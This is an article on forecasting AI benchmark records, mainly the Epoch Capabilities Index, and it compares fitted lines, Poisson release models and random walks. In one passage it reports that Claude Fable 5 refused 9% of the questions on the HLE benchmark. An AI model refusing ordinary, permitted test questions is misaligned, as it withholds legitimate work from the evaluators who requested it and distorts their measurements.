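Hard questions can also cause a plateau. FrontierMath has 295 problems in its three easier tiers and 43 in Tier 4, so a model that solved all the easier ones and none of Tier 4 would score 87%. Gaining the last 13 points would require a higher level of ability. This kind of plateau can end suddenly, as it did in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 32% on Tier 4 in December 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which is one miss on the 41 private problems. By late November, another result had raised the record to 100%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part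 of it, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores.

ARC-AGI-2 has a less obvious ceiling. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average human score on the tasks that count at 53% or lower. The designers required only that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solve it. Some tasks may therefore have several defensible answers, only one of which is marked correct, and the post predicted that no model would ever score above 95%. The record is now 95%, which leaves about six of the 120 tasks unsolved. Scores may stop there, but the post had not expected 85% either.

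### Revised, retired and unreported benchmarks

Revising a benchmark can turn a nearly unreachable threshold into one that models soon pass. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 62% on the old Tier 4, so a contract on 80% would have had almost no chance of paying out. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% on the new version within three months.

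Epoch AI also rescored notable older models, which generally raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. As with the ECI, the forecaster should rebuild the record series from the rescored values. Smaller corrections matter too, because one Tier 4 problem is worth about two points. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted several models' scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

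When a benchmark is retired, the record may stop rising because nobody reports new scores. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic still published a score for Mythos Preview but, according to CodingFleet, no separate score for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found that about 30% of its tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. Forecasters have to allow for the chance that nobody publishes a passing score. If there is a 90% chance that some model could reach the score, and a 70% chance that someone would then run the test and publish the result, the chance of a recorded pass is 63%.

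*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the questions, and that the model refused 9% of the questions on HLE. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, had Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and published a combined score of 53%. Opus 4.8 scored below 46% on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the refused questions, it added roughly 4 points, and Fable 5 alone would have scored about 49%. Whether this result took HLE's record past 50% depends on how the tester counts refusals.

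The software around the model can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. A contract on reaching 80% that does not name the setup could have paid out in September or could still be open, depending on which score counts.

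## Turning a rate into a probability of passing a threshold

On 9 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.48. A forecaster on that day might have wanted to know how likely some model was to reach 175, or 180, by 9 June 2027. The thresholds require gains of

175 − 162.48 = 12.52 points

180 − 162.48 = 17.52 points

At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 175 lies near the middle of the likely range and 180 well above it. Four common methods can be used to estimate the odds of passing each threshold from the 13 records that reasoning models had set since September 2024. All four use raw points because the ECI has no maximum. For percentage scores, the same steps apply to logits.

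The example uses the ECI values that Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian model for estimating the scores (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so a forecaster starting today should download the whole series again.

### Counting past 12-month gains

The simplest method is to count how often the record rose by the required amount within 12 months. A new record was set on 9 June 2026, so the closest comparisons are 12-month periods that also began on the day of a new record.

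| Year begins with | Date | Record that day | Record a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 150.00 | 13.36 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 155.07 | 12.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 158.55 | 13.92 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 158.55 | 11.49 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 162.48 | 14.97 |

The last year ends one day after the starting date, so its gain is correct only if no model set a record on 10 June 2026. Three of the five gains are at least 12.52, which gives a 60% chance of reaching 175. None is close to 17.52, which gives a 0% chance of reaching 180.

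The year that began with o1 missed by 0.12 points, and the 90% interval for o1's score is 2.8 points wide. If o1 had scored slightly lower, the count would be four out of five. The five years also overlap heavily, because the whole series covers 635 days, less than two full years. A count of zero out of five therefore doesn't rule out a gain of 17.52.

A forecaster could instead start a window on every day, which gives 271 windows with gains from 11.5 to 18.4 points. Of these, 214 (79%) gain at least 12.52 points and six (2%) gain at least 17.52. The six begin between 11 and 16 December 2024, just before o1 came out, and end just after GPT-5.2 Pro did. Windows that start between records tend to show larger gains than windows that start on the day of a record, because developers have already made some of the progress that the next record will reveal. The year in this example starts on the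 day of a record, so 60% suits it better than 79%.

### Fitting a line

A straight line through the 13 records, with time in days since 12 September 2024, is

ECI = 137.30 + 0.0388 × days

The slope is 14.2 points a year. Since 9 June 2027 is day 1,000, the line predicts 137.30 + 38.83 = 176.13 for a record-setting model released that day.

To get a probability, the forecaster also needs the likely size of the error. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the standard error of such a prediction:

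standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical distance between a record and the line, 1.156 points, and n is the number of records, 13. The average record date x̄ is day 358.6, and Sxx, the sum of the squared distances of the record dates from that average, is 452,049. Inside the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new record itself, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. That term grows as the forecast moves away from the data. For day 1,000,

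standard error = 1.156 × √(1 + 0.077 + 0.910) = 1.63 points

The threshold of 175 is 0.69 standard errors below the prediction, since (175 − 176.13)/1.63 = −0.69, and 180 is 2.38 standard errors above it. The t-distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails to allow for estimating s from few data, converts these distances into probabilities. With 11 degrees of freedom (13 records minus the two fitted numbers), the chance of reaching 175 is 75% and the chance of reaching 180 is 2%. The 90% prediction interval runs from 173.2 to 179.1.

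The formula assumes more than the ECI series can support. According to Penn State, it applies to dates within the range of the data, but day 1,000 is a year beyond the last record. It also requires independent, normally distributed errors, but a record can never be lower than the one before it. Most importantly, it assumes that the line will stay straight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this by extending the trend in top scores from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and the line was slightly too low over the following year.

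The prediction also needs a correction because the line passes through scores on the days when models came out. Between releases, the line keeps rising while the record stays the same. Averaged over every day of the series, the record was 32 days old, and the line rises 0.0388 points a day, so the record was on average 32 × 0.0388 = 1.2 points below the line. Nobody could know a year ahead whether a model would come out on the deadline, 9 June 2027, so the prediction for that day should be about 174.9 instead of 176.1. This lowers the chance of reaching 175 from 75% to 47%, and the chance of reaching 180 to below 1%.

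Epoch AI's prediction interval for 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4, about twice as wide as the textbook formula's 167.3 to 172.6, and it extends further above the fitted line than below it. Epoch AI drew 500 alternative versions of the ECI scores, reflecting the uncertainty in each score, fitted a line to each version and combined the resulting predictions. If the upper edge keeps rising at its late-2026 pace, it will reach about 184 by 9 June 2027, so the chance of reaching 180 would be above 5%. Part of the extra width may come from counting the same noise twice, since the scatter around the original line already includes errors in the scores.

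### Treating progress as releases of random size

The third method models the record as a compound Poisson process, in which new records arrive at random times and each raises the top score by a random amount. The gain over the year is the sum of these increases.

After the first record, 12 more arrived in 635 days and added 25.84 points in total. That gives

λ = 12/635 × 365 = 6.90 records a year

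average step = 25.84/12 = 2.15 points

expected gain = 6.90 × 2.15 = 14.9 points a year

The chance of exactly n records in a year is

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ/n!

For seven records this gives 14.9%. The forecaster then needs the chance that n steps, each drawn at random from the 12 past steps, add up to at least 12.52 points. The past steps range from 0.29 points (GPT-5 Pro) to 6.03 (o1), so two steps add up to at most 12.06 points, which is too few. The table groups the results by the number of records.

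| Records in the year | Chance of that many | Chance they reach 175 | Chance they reach 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 4–5 | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| 6–7 | 30% | 62% | 18% |
| 8–9 | 23% | 91% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 16% | 99% | 88% |

Multiplying the chances in each row and adding the products gives about a 60% chance of passing 175 and a 32% chance of passing 180. The 180 figure is 16 times the estimate from the fitted line, even though both methods use the same records and predict similar average progress.

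### A random walk with drift

A random walk with drift moves up or down by a random amount in each short period and rises by μ points a year on average. After T years, its total change has a normal distribution with mean μT and standard deviation σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation after one year.

The drift is the total gain divided by the total time:

μ = 25.84/635 × 365 = 14.85 points a year

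To estimate σ, the forecaster takes the difference between each step and the gain expected from drift during the wait before it, squares that difference and divides it by the length of the wait. Adding the 12 results, dividing by 11 and converting to years gives σ² = 21.2, so σ is 4.6 points. OpenAI's o3 accounts for 31% of the sum because it raised the record by 2.43 points 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, when drift would have added 0.65.

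Since a brief peak is enough for a threshold contract, the forecaster needs the chance that the walk touches the level at all. Lecture notes by Huang, *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derive the chance for a gain of d points:

P(touch) = Φ((μT − d)/(σ√T)) + e^(2μd/σ²) × Φ((−d − μT)/(σ√T))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The first term is the chance that the walk ends the period above the threshold. The second is the chance that it touches the threshold but ends below it.

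Huang first considers paths that end at a given point. Once the endpoint is known, the drift doesn't affect how the path got there, so this step can ignore it. Without drift, every path that touches the threshold and ends some distance below it has an equally likely mirror image that ends the same distance above it. The chance that a path ending at a gain of x, below d, touched d on the way is therefore e^(−2d(d − x)/(σ²T)). If the walk ends two points short of 175, for instance, the chance that it touched 175 earlier is e^(−2 × 12.52 × 2/21.2), or 9%. Averaging over all possible endpoints, with the drift included in their probabilities, gives the formula.

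With T = 1,

175: Φ(0.507) + e^17.58 × Φ(−5.95) = 0.694 + 0.057 = 75%

180: Φ(−0.580) + e^24.61 × Φ(−7.04) = 0.281 + 0.047 = 33%

The second term is meant for a series that can fall, such as the score of the model at the top of Arena. An ECI record doesn't fall unless Epoch AI re-estimates it, so a forecaster can drop that term, which gives probabilities of 69% and 28%.

### Why the methods disagree about 180

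| Method | Expected record on 9 June 2027 | Standard deviation or standard error | Chance of 175 | Chance of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past years that began on a record day | 175.7 | 1.3 | 60% | 0% |
| Fitted line | 176.1 | 1.6 | 75% | 2% |
| Releases of random size | 177.3 | 6.9 | 60% | 32% |
| Random walk with drift | 177.3 | 4.6 | 75% | 33% |

All four methods give central estimates for the record between 175.7 and 177.3. The lower threshold is just under these estimates, so each method gives it a somewhat better than even chance, however wide its range. The upper threshold, 180, is 2.7 to 4.3 points above them. That is more than two standard errors for the fitted line, but well under one standard deviation for the release method and the random walk. The probability of passing 180 therefore depends almost entirely on each method's spread.

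The spread depends on whether a surprise lasts. On the fitted line, a model that beats the trend by two points has no lasting effect, because the next record should be back near the line. In the random walk and the release method, every later record builds on those two points, so surprises accumulate over the year.

The ECI records look more like the line. In the first 271 days there were four new records, a rate of 5.4 a year, with an average step of 2.72 points. In the next 364 days there were eight, a rate of 8.0 a year, with an average step of 1.87 points. The frequency rose by half and the steps shrank by a third, so the yearly gain hardly changed, from 14.6 points to 15.0. The release method treats the number of records and the size of the steps as unrelated, so it includes years with many large steps and years with few small ones.

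A Poisson process also makes the waits too irregular. Their standard deviation would equal their average, 53 days, but the actual standard deviation is 26 days. Resampling the actual waits and steps lowers the standard deviation of the yearly gain from 6.9 points to about 4.7, and the chances become roughly 61% for 175 and 22% for 180.

The range should also be narrower if long waits tend to end in large steps, which would make up for lost time. The evidence for this is thin. The largest step, to o1, followed a wait of 96 days, but Gemini 2.5 Pro added only 1.96 points after the longest wait, 104 days. The correlation between wait length and step size is 0.28 with o1 and −0.25 without it.

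The random walk has a similar weakness, because short-term noise inflates σ. If the records followed a random walk, estimating σ from every second record would give about the same answer as using them all. Starting from o1-mini, the estimate from every second record is 2.8 instead of 4.6, because many small steps came next to large ones. With σ at 2.8, the chance of reaching 180 falls from 33% to 19%, and the chance of reaching 175 rises to 83%.

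The fitted line errs in the other direction, because its standard error of 1.6 points assumes that records will stay as close to the line next year as they did in the past 21 months, and that the slope is known to within a point or so a year. A new training method or a shortage of computing power could change the slope by more than that, and the formula allows for neither. The line would have to rise about 18 points a year to reach 180 by the deadline, and the formula gives that almost no chance.

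After these corrections, the four methods give a 60%, 47%, 61% and 83% chance of passing 175, and a 0%, under 1%, 22% and 19% chance of passing 180. A reasonable forecast on 9 June 2026 would have been a little over 60% for 175 and between 10% and 15% for 180. The four methods average about 10% for 180, and the range extends to 15% to allow for a change of pace, which none of them includes. Agreement among the methods adds little confidence because they all use the same 13 numbers.

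### Using the release calendar

The methods so far spread progress evenly over the year, but records are set on launch days, and a forecaster often knows something about the launches ahead. Epoch AI's data include models that didn't set a record, so the forecaster can work out how often each company's launches set one. The table covers the 635 days after o1-mini's release and counts all the models a company launched on one day as a single launch.

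| Company | Launch days | Records | Share that set a record | Expected records a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 9 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Google | 18 | 2 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 1 | 8% | 0.6 |
| All others | – | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The expected records add up to 6.9 a year, the same rate as before. The table becomes useful when the forecaster replaces the averages with specific launches:

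expected records = sum over launches of P(launch before the deadline) × P(record if launched)

The type of launch matters as much as the company. Many of OpenAI's launches that set no record were small or cheap models such as o3-mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Of its ten launches of a new top reasoning model after o1-mini, nine set a record, all but GPT-5.1. If a forecaster expects one such launch near the deadline but sees a 50% chance of it coming after the deadline, that risk lowers the expected number of records by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

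In the release method, one expected record more or less changes the odds as follows.

| Expected records in the year | Chance of 175 | Chance of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 47% | 21% |
| 6.9 | 60% | 32% |
| 7.9 | 71% | 44% |

Expecting 0.45 fewer records therefore lowers the chance of passing 175 by about 6 percentage points. News about OpenAI's plans should usually change the forecast more than news about Anthropic's, although Anthropic's 8% may now be too low given Claude Fable 5.

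Counting launches can also mislead. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main releases of seven companies and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone. If each launch had added as much as before, the ECI record would have risen much faster after 2024. Instead it kept rising by about 15 points a year, because more frequent releases brought smaller gains. A forecaster who expects more records because companies are releasing more often should also expect a smaller average gain from each record.

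Delays are easier to interpret when they affect a particular release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay from 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. For a deadline in June 2027, the delay matters only if the model would otherwise have come out in time, and it matters less if Anthropic can still raise the record with newer versions of existing models.

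Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It adds that Anthropic launched products throughout the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. This could affect the ECI more directly than the pretraining delay, because a model needs four benchmark scores to enter the index, and one that few outsiders can test may never get them.

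### When months pass without a record

Fewer launches remain as the deadline approaches, so in the release method the forecaster multiplies λ by the fraction of the year left and repeats the calculation. The table shows the result if the record is still 162.48.

| Months without a new record | Expected records left | Chance of 175 | Chance of 180 | Chance of so long a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
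| 0 | 6.9 | 60% | 32% | – |
| 3 | 5.2 | 37% | 14% | 18% |
| 6 | 3.4 | 15% | 4% | 3% |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

The chance of passing a threshold falls faster than the time left. If the record hasn't moved after six months, the chance of passing 175 within the year has fallen by three quarters, because the whole gain of 12.52 points has to come in the remaining six months. The chance of passing 180 falls even faster.

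A long wait is also evidence that records have become less frequent. After six months without one, the series would contain 12 new records in about 817 days, or 5.4 a year instead of 6.9. At the lower rate, the chance of reaching 175 after six months without a record is 7%, about half the figure in the table.

The fitted line gives a very different result because a month without a record adds no point to the fit. Its prediction for 9 June 2027 stays at 176.1 until a new record arrives. This is reasonable if companies haven't launched anything, since they may be about to release several months of progress at once, but much less reasonable if they have launched their best models and all fell short of the record.

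The odds should therefore drop mainly when strong launches miss the record, and only slowly in between. Two strong launches missed it in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 on 24 July. Both were less than 1.5 points below the record, but OpenAI's top reasoning models had missed only once in their ten previous launches, so GPT-5.6 Sol's miss was stronger evidence of a slowdown than a month without strong launches would have been.

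By 1 September, after 84 days without a record, the release method would have given about a 39% chance of passing 175 and a 16% chance of passing 180. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and Lee gave it 166. That narrowed the gaps to 9 and 14 points and raised the chances to about 61% and 30%, close to where they had started.

After each new record, the forecaster should update the gap to the threshold, the time left and the rate. If the benchmark's operator needs time to test a new model, the forecaster should count the time left to a date some weeks before the deadline.

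### Checking the whole ladder

The probability of passing a threshold by a given date cannot increase as the threshold rises, because a model that reaches 180 has also reached 175. A forecast that gives 180 a higher chance than 175 by the same date must therefore contain an error, whatever the data.

If the forecaster uses any one of the four methods for every threshold, a higher threshold never gets a higher probability than a lower one. Mixing methods can break this rule. For 176, the score rose enough in two of the five past years that began on a record day, which gives 40%. For 177, the random walk gives 59%. Each figure is correct for its method, but together they make the harder threshold more likely. To avoid this, the forecaster can calculate the probabilities for all thresholds with each method and then average across methods, keeping each method's weight the same at every threshold.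 If every method's probabilities fall as the threshold rises, so does the average.

Another way to ensure that a higher threshold never gets a higher probability is to divide the possible scores into bands, assign a probability to each and add them up from the top. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses bands like these. In April 2026, its traders gave these probabilities for the highest score by the end of the year.

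| Band | Probability of the band | Probability of reaching its lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 185 or more | 8% | 8% |
| 180–185 | 11% | 19% |
| 175–180 | 26% | 45% |
| 170–175 | 28% | 73% |
| 165–170 | 18% | 91% |

Each row adds a probability that can't be negative, so the totals in the last column can only rise as the threshold falls.

Similarly, the chance of reaching a score by June 2027 can't be lower than the chance of reaching it by December 2026. Manifold's traders put the chance of 180 by December at 19%, which is inconsistent with the fitted line's 2% for a deadline five months later. The forecaster has to decide which is wrong or look for a difference in the rules, such as Manifold's use of the scores that Epoch AI reports at the end of the year.

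When a Yes contract on a higher threshold costs more than one on a lower threshold, a trader can make a nearly riskless profit. Suppose Yes on 175 costs 30 cents and Yes on 180 costs 35, so No on 180 costs 65. A trader who buys Yes on 175 and No on 180 pays 95 cents. The No contract pays a dollar if the record ends below 175, the Yes contract pays a dollar if it reaches 180, and both pay if it ends in between. Before fees, the trader earns at least 5 cents, as long as both contracts use the same score, deadline and rules.

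## What a short series cannot show

The forecast for 9 June 2027 gives a little over a 60% chance of an ECI of 175 and a 10% to 15% chance of 180. It is based on 13 records from 21 months. Three more models have set records since then, which allows a small test of the fitted line. The latest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 5 or 6 points above the line. Several weaknesses of a short series could cause a miss that large, and most of them were already visible in the 13 records.

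### How many years the data contain

Of the 271 overlapping 12-month windows in the series, one for each possible starting day, 79% gained the 12.52 points needed to reach 175. If the windows were independent, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.79 × 0.21/271) = 0.025

and the true figure would probably lie within 5 percentage points of 79%. But two windows that start a day apart have 364 of their 365 days in common. The whole series covers 635 days, or 1.74 separate years. Putting 1.74 in place of 271 gives a standard error of 0.31, so the true share could be almost anything.

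A count of zero is equally weak evidence. The record did not rise by the 17.52 points needed to reach 180 in any of the five years that began on a record day. After n independent years without an event, the highest yearly probability that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent years without the event | Highest plausible yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 271 | 1% |
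| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |

If an event never occurs in a short series, its observed frequency is 0%, even though it may still happen. A common correction is the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. It turns zero out of five into 1/7, or 14%, and zero out of two into 1/4, or 25%. Neither estimate is a good forecast on its own, but both are better than 0%.

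### Where the line starts

The line through all 13 records rises 14.2 points a year. The next table gives fits from other starting points, using the scores Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026. Every fit ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| First record in the fit | Records | Points a year | Prediction for 9 November 2026 | Prediction for 9 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 | 13.6 | 166.8 | 174.7 |
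| o1-mini (September 2024) | 13 | 14.2 | 167.9 | 176.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 10 | 14.5 | 168.2 | 176.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | 16.7 | 169.8 | 179.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 7 | 18.3 | 170.9 | 181.5 |

Starting the line at GPT-5 Pro instead of o1-mini raises the prediction for June 2027 by 5.4 points, to more than 180. Much of the steepness comes from GPT-5 Pro, which scored 2.2 points below the 13-record line. A line that begins there starts low and has to rise quickly to reach the later records.

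In the first row, 18 records give nearly the same slope as 13 partly by luck, because a single straight line averages the slow stretch before the first reasoning models with the jump that followed.

A forecaster who tries several start dates and keeps the one that looks best will usually be too confident in it. It is safer to base the date on an event outside the scores, such as the release of the first reasoning models, and to report how much the forecast changes with other defensible dates.

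### Curves that fit equally well

A quadratic curve, which adds a term in the square of time so that the pace can change, fits the 13 records about as well as a straight line. Its typical miss is 1.15 points, against 1.16 for the line. The two differ by 0.6 points on the day of the last record, but the quadratic is 2.0 points higher six months later and 4.1 points higher after a year, at 180.2 against 176.1.

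The records are not enough to determine which is right. The estimated bend is about the same size as its standard error, so a slight downward bend is also consistent with the data.

One way to choose between curves is to test them on data held back from the fit. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves worked this way. From slowest to fastest growth, the curves were:

- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
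- a line with at most one bend, at a date that the fitting procedure finds
- a line that steepens with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its error on later models. It then added one observation to the fit and repeated the test until the data ran out. It scored the curves by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. Epoch AI looked at several horizons, from the next model to a full year, but decided in advance to rank the curves by their error over six months. A longer horizon would have been closer to the one-year question but would have left fewer test periods.

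The two separate lines fit best on the three measures that sped up, but on each measure alone several faster-than-linear curves fit nearly as well. Epoch AI tested the ranking by dropping one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days, and ranking the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall best fit in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves did, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

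The quadratic example suggests why a handful of held-back records cannot separate two curves that imply very different scores a year ahead. The curves may be only two points apart after six months, while individual records scatter around either one by more than a point. The test can rule out curves that are badly wrong, such as a single straight line through all the ECI data, but it gives little help in choosing among the remaining curves for a forecast a year ahead.

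### Elaborate methods and "no change"

More sophisticated forecasting methods help less than one might hope. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) collected 12 datasets of questions with dates, on subjects such as patents, medicine and court cases, and tested 19 openly available models on them. They then used each model's scores on older questions to predict its score on questions from the next year or month.

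The baseline was the average of all past scores, which is how most benchmarks report results. The "no change" method repeats the latest score. Exponential smoothing averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight, and a damped trend continues the recent trend but gradually levels off. ARIMA predicts from recent scores and recent forecast errors. Chronos-2 is an AI model built to forecast time series. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

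| Method | Error, next year | Cut in error | Error, next month | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | – | 2.16 | – |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 11% | 1.53 | 29% |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 23% | 1.39 | 36% |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 27% | 1.43 | 34% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 32% | 1.37 | 37% |
| No change | 2.00 | 35% | 1.74 | 20% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 37% | 1.34 | 38% |

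In forecasts for the next year, Chronos-2 barely beat predicting no change. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 1,055 dated problems, predicting no change had the lowest error of all the methods, 45% below the baseline's.

These results don't transfer directly to leaderboard records. Thomas and colleagues predicted a fixed model's score as the questions changed, and that score can rise or fall. A record rises as companies release new models, so a forecast of "no change" would have been 11 to 15 points too low in each of the five ECI years that began on a record day. The more useful warning is that the straight line was the weakest of the time-aware methods at a one-year horizon, where some histories had as few as five data points. Letting the trend fade reduced its error.

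### Breaks that show up late

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the period their data come from. A structural break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress, violates that assumption and usually takes many months to recognize.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates such a break in the ECI to 8 April 2024, using data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break. For this analysis Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 17 records, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a point. It tried 5,000 dates for that point and kept the one with the smallest errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

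The date and size of the speed-up are uncertain even in hindsight. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up factor ranged from 1.3 to 3.1. The two-line fit beat a single line in 90% of resampled datasets on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one.

The best date is also five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI later treated as the turning point. This is probably because the two lines have to meet. They cannot represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the high scores of late 2024.

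A forecaster working in September 2024 would have had none of this information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended a trend forward from that month as a deliberately hard test, since every model that raised the record afterwards was a reasoning model. The extended trend ended up slightly too low.

A rough repeat of the exercise on the ECI gives a larger error, and the size of the error depends on how much history the forecaster used. The target is GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025. The scores are later estimates, so someone forecasting at the time would have seen slightly different ones.

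| Records used | Points a year | Prediction for August 2025 | Textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, from December 2021 | 8.3 | 140 | 127–153 |
| Five, from March 2023 | 2.3 | 131 | 124–138 |

The five most recent records lay close to a line with a shallow slope, so the forecast based on them had a narrow interval and missed by 19 points. The longer series was more erratic, which made its interval wide enough to include the result, although its central forecast was still 10 points too low. A smooth recent stretch can therefore make a forecast look more reliable than it is.

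*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly a method could detect a break, using simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up. More noise made detection much slower. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any speed-up, and in up to 54% under some conditions. On the real data, it estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the paper's threshold of 2.

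Such an alarm is weak evidence. Suppose a real doubling happens in one year out of four, and the method always detects it but also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other years. Real alarms would then occur in 25% of years and false ones in 0.75 × 38% = 28.5%, so fewer than half of all alarms would be real.

Forecasters now face the same difficulty with METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models are rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the rate rose from about 15 points a year before October 2025 to about 29 since then, and the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The data still fit either a single jump or a lasting faster pace, which would lead to very different scores in 2027.

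### Clustered releases

The fitted line treats the 13 records as independent observations, but some come from closely related models, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Leaving out the two "pro" versions keeps the slope at 14.2 points a year, but including them makes the series look more informative than it is.

Companies also release models close together. The record stood at 162.48 for 84 days after Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) then published its results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. By the first scores Lee reported, 164 and 166, the record rose 3.5 points in two days, a quarter of a normal year's gain, and none of that rise would have counted for a contract that closed on 31 August.

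The timing may reflect competition. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* notes that the two companies charge the same basic prices and interprets this as direct competition. If companies time their launches in response to each other, their delays may also be linked. Multiplying the chances that each company misses a deadline would then understate the chance that they all do.

Clustered releases can also distort a comparison of curves. If companies release models more often but each adds less, counting every release equally can make progress seem faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore repeated its comparison on daily data, drawing straight lines between successive records so that a busy month would not count more than a quiet one. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

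### Revised scores

The latest scores in a series are often the most likely to change. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch AI had put Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By 1 September their scores had risen to 162.48 and 161.71, so Fable 5 had passed a threshold of 162 that it missed at launch.

The score of the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 has changed more. It was 152.0 points in Epoch AI's data from December 2025, 153.3 in September 2026 and 155 on Epoch AI's page for the model in November. The model was released a year earlier, yet its score rose by 3 points, which is more than two months of progress at the usual pace.

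Other indexes can change faster. Artificial Analysis replaced its composite index twice within about a week in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version. Four days later, after the company had dropped a saturated test and added new ones, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, with two more tests added, both models scored 53. A forecaster who joined the three versions into one series would have recorded a 13-point fall in the best score.

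### Testing the line on later models

The line fitted to 13 records can now be tested against models that were not used to fit it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's pages listed 173 as the best score on the index. Globaia, which plots the same index, lists 174 and names the model as Claude Fable 5.2. The scores probably differ by a point because the data were downloaded on different days.

| Model | Date | Line | Textbook 95% interval | Score |
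|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 165.2 | 162.2–168.2 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.3–168.3 | 166, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.8–171.0 | 173 or 174 |

The line was within about a point of the first scores of both September models, but 5 or 6 points too low in November. It is also too low if the target is the record on 1 December instead of on a launch day. It predicts 168.8 for that date, with an interval of 165.6 to 171.9, but the record was already at least 173.

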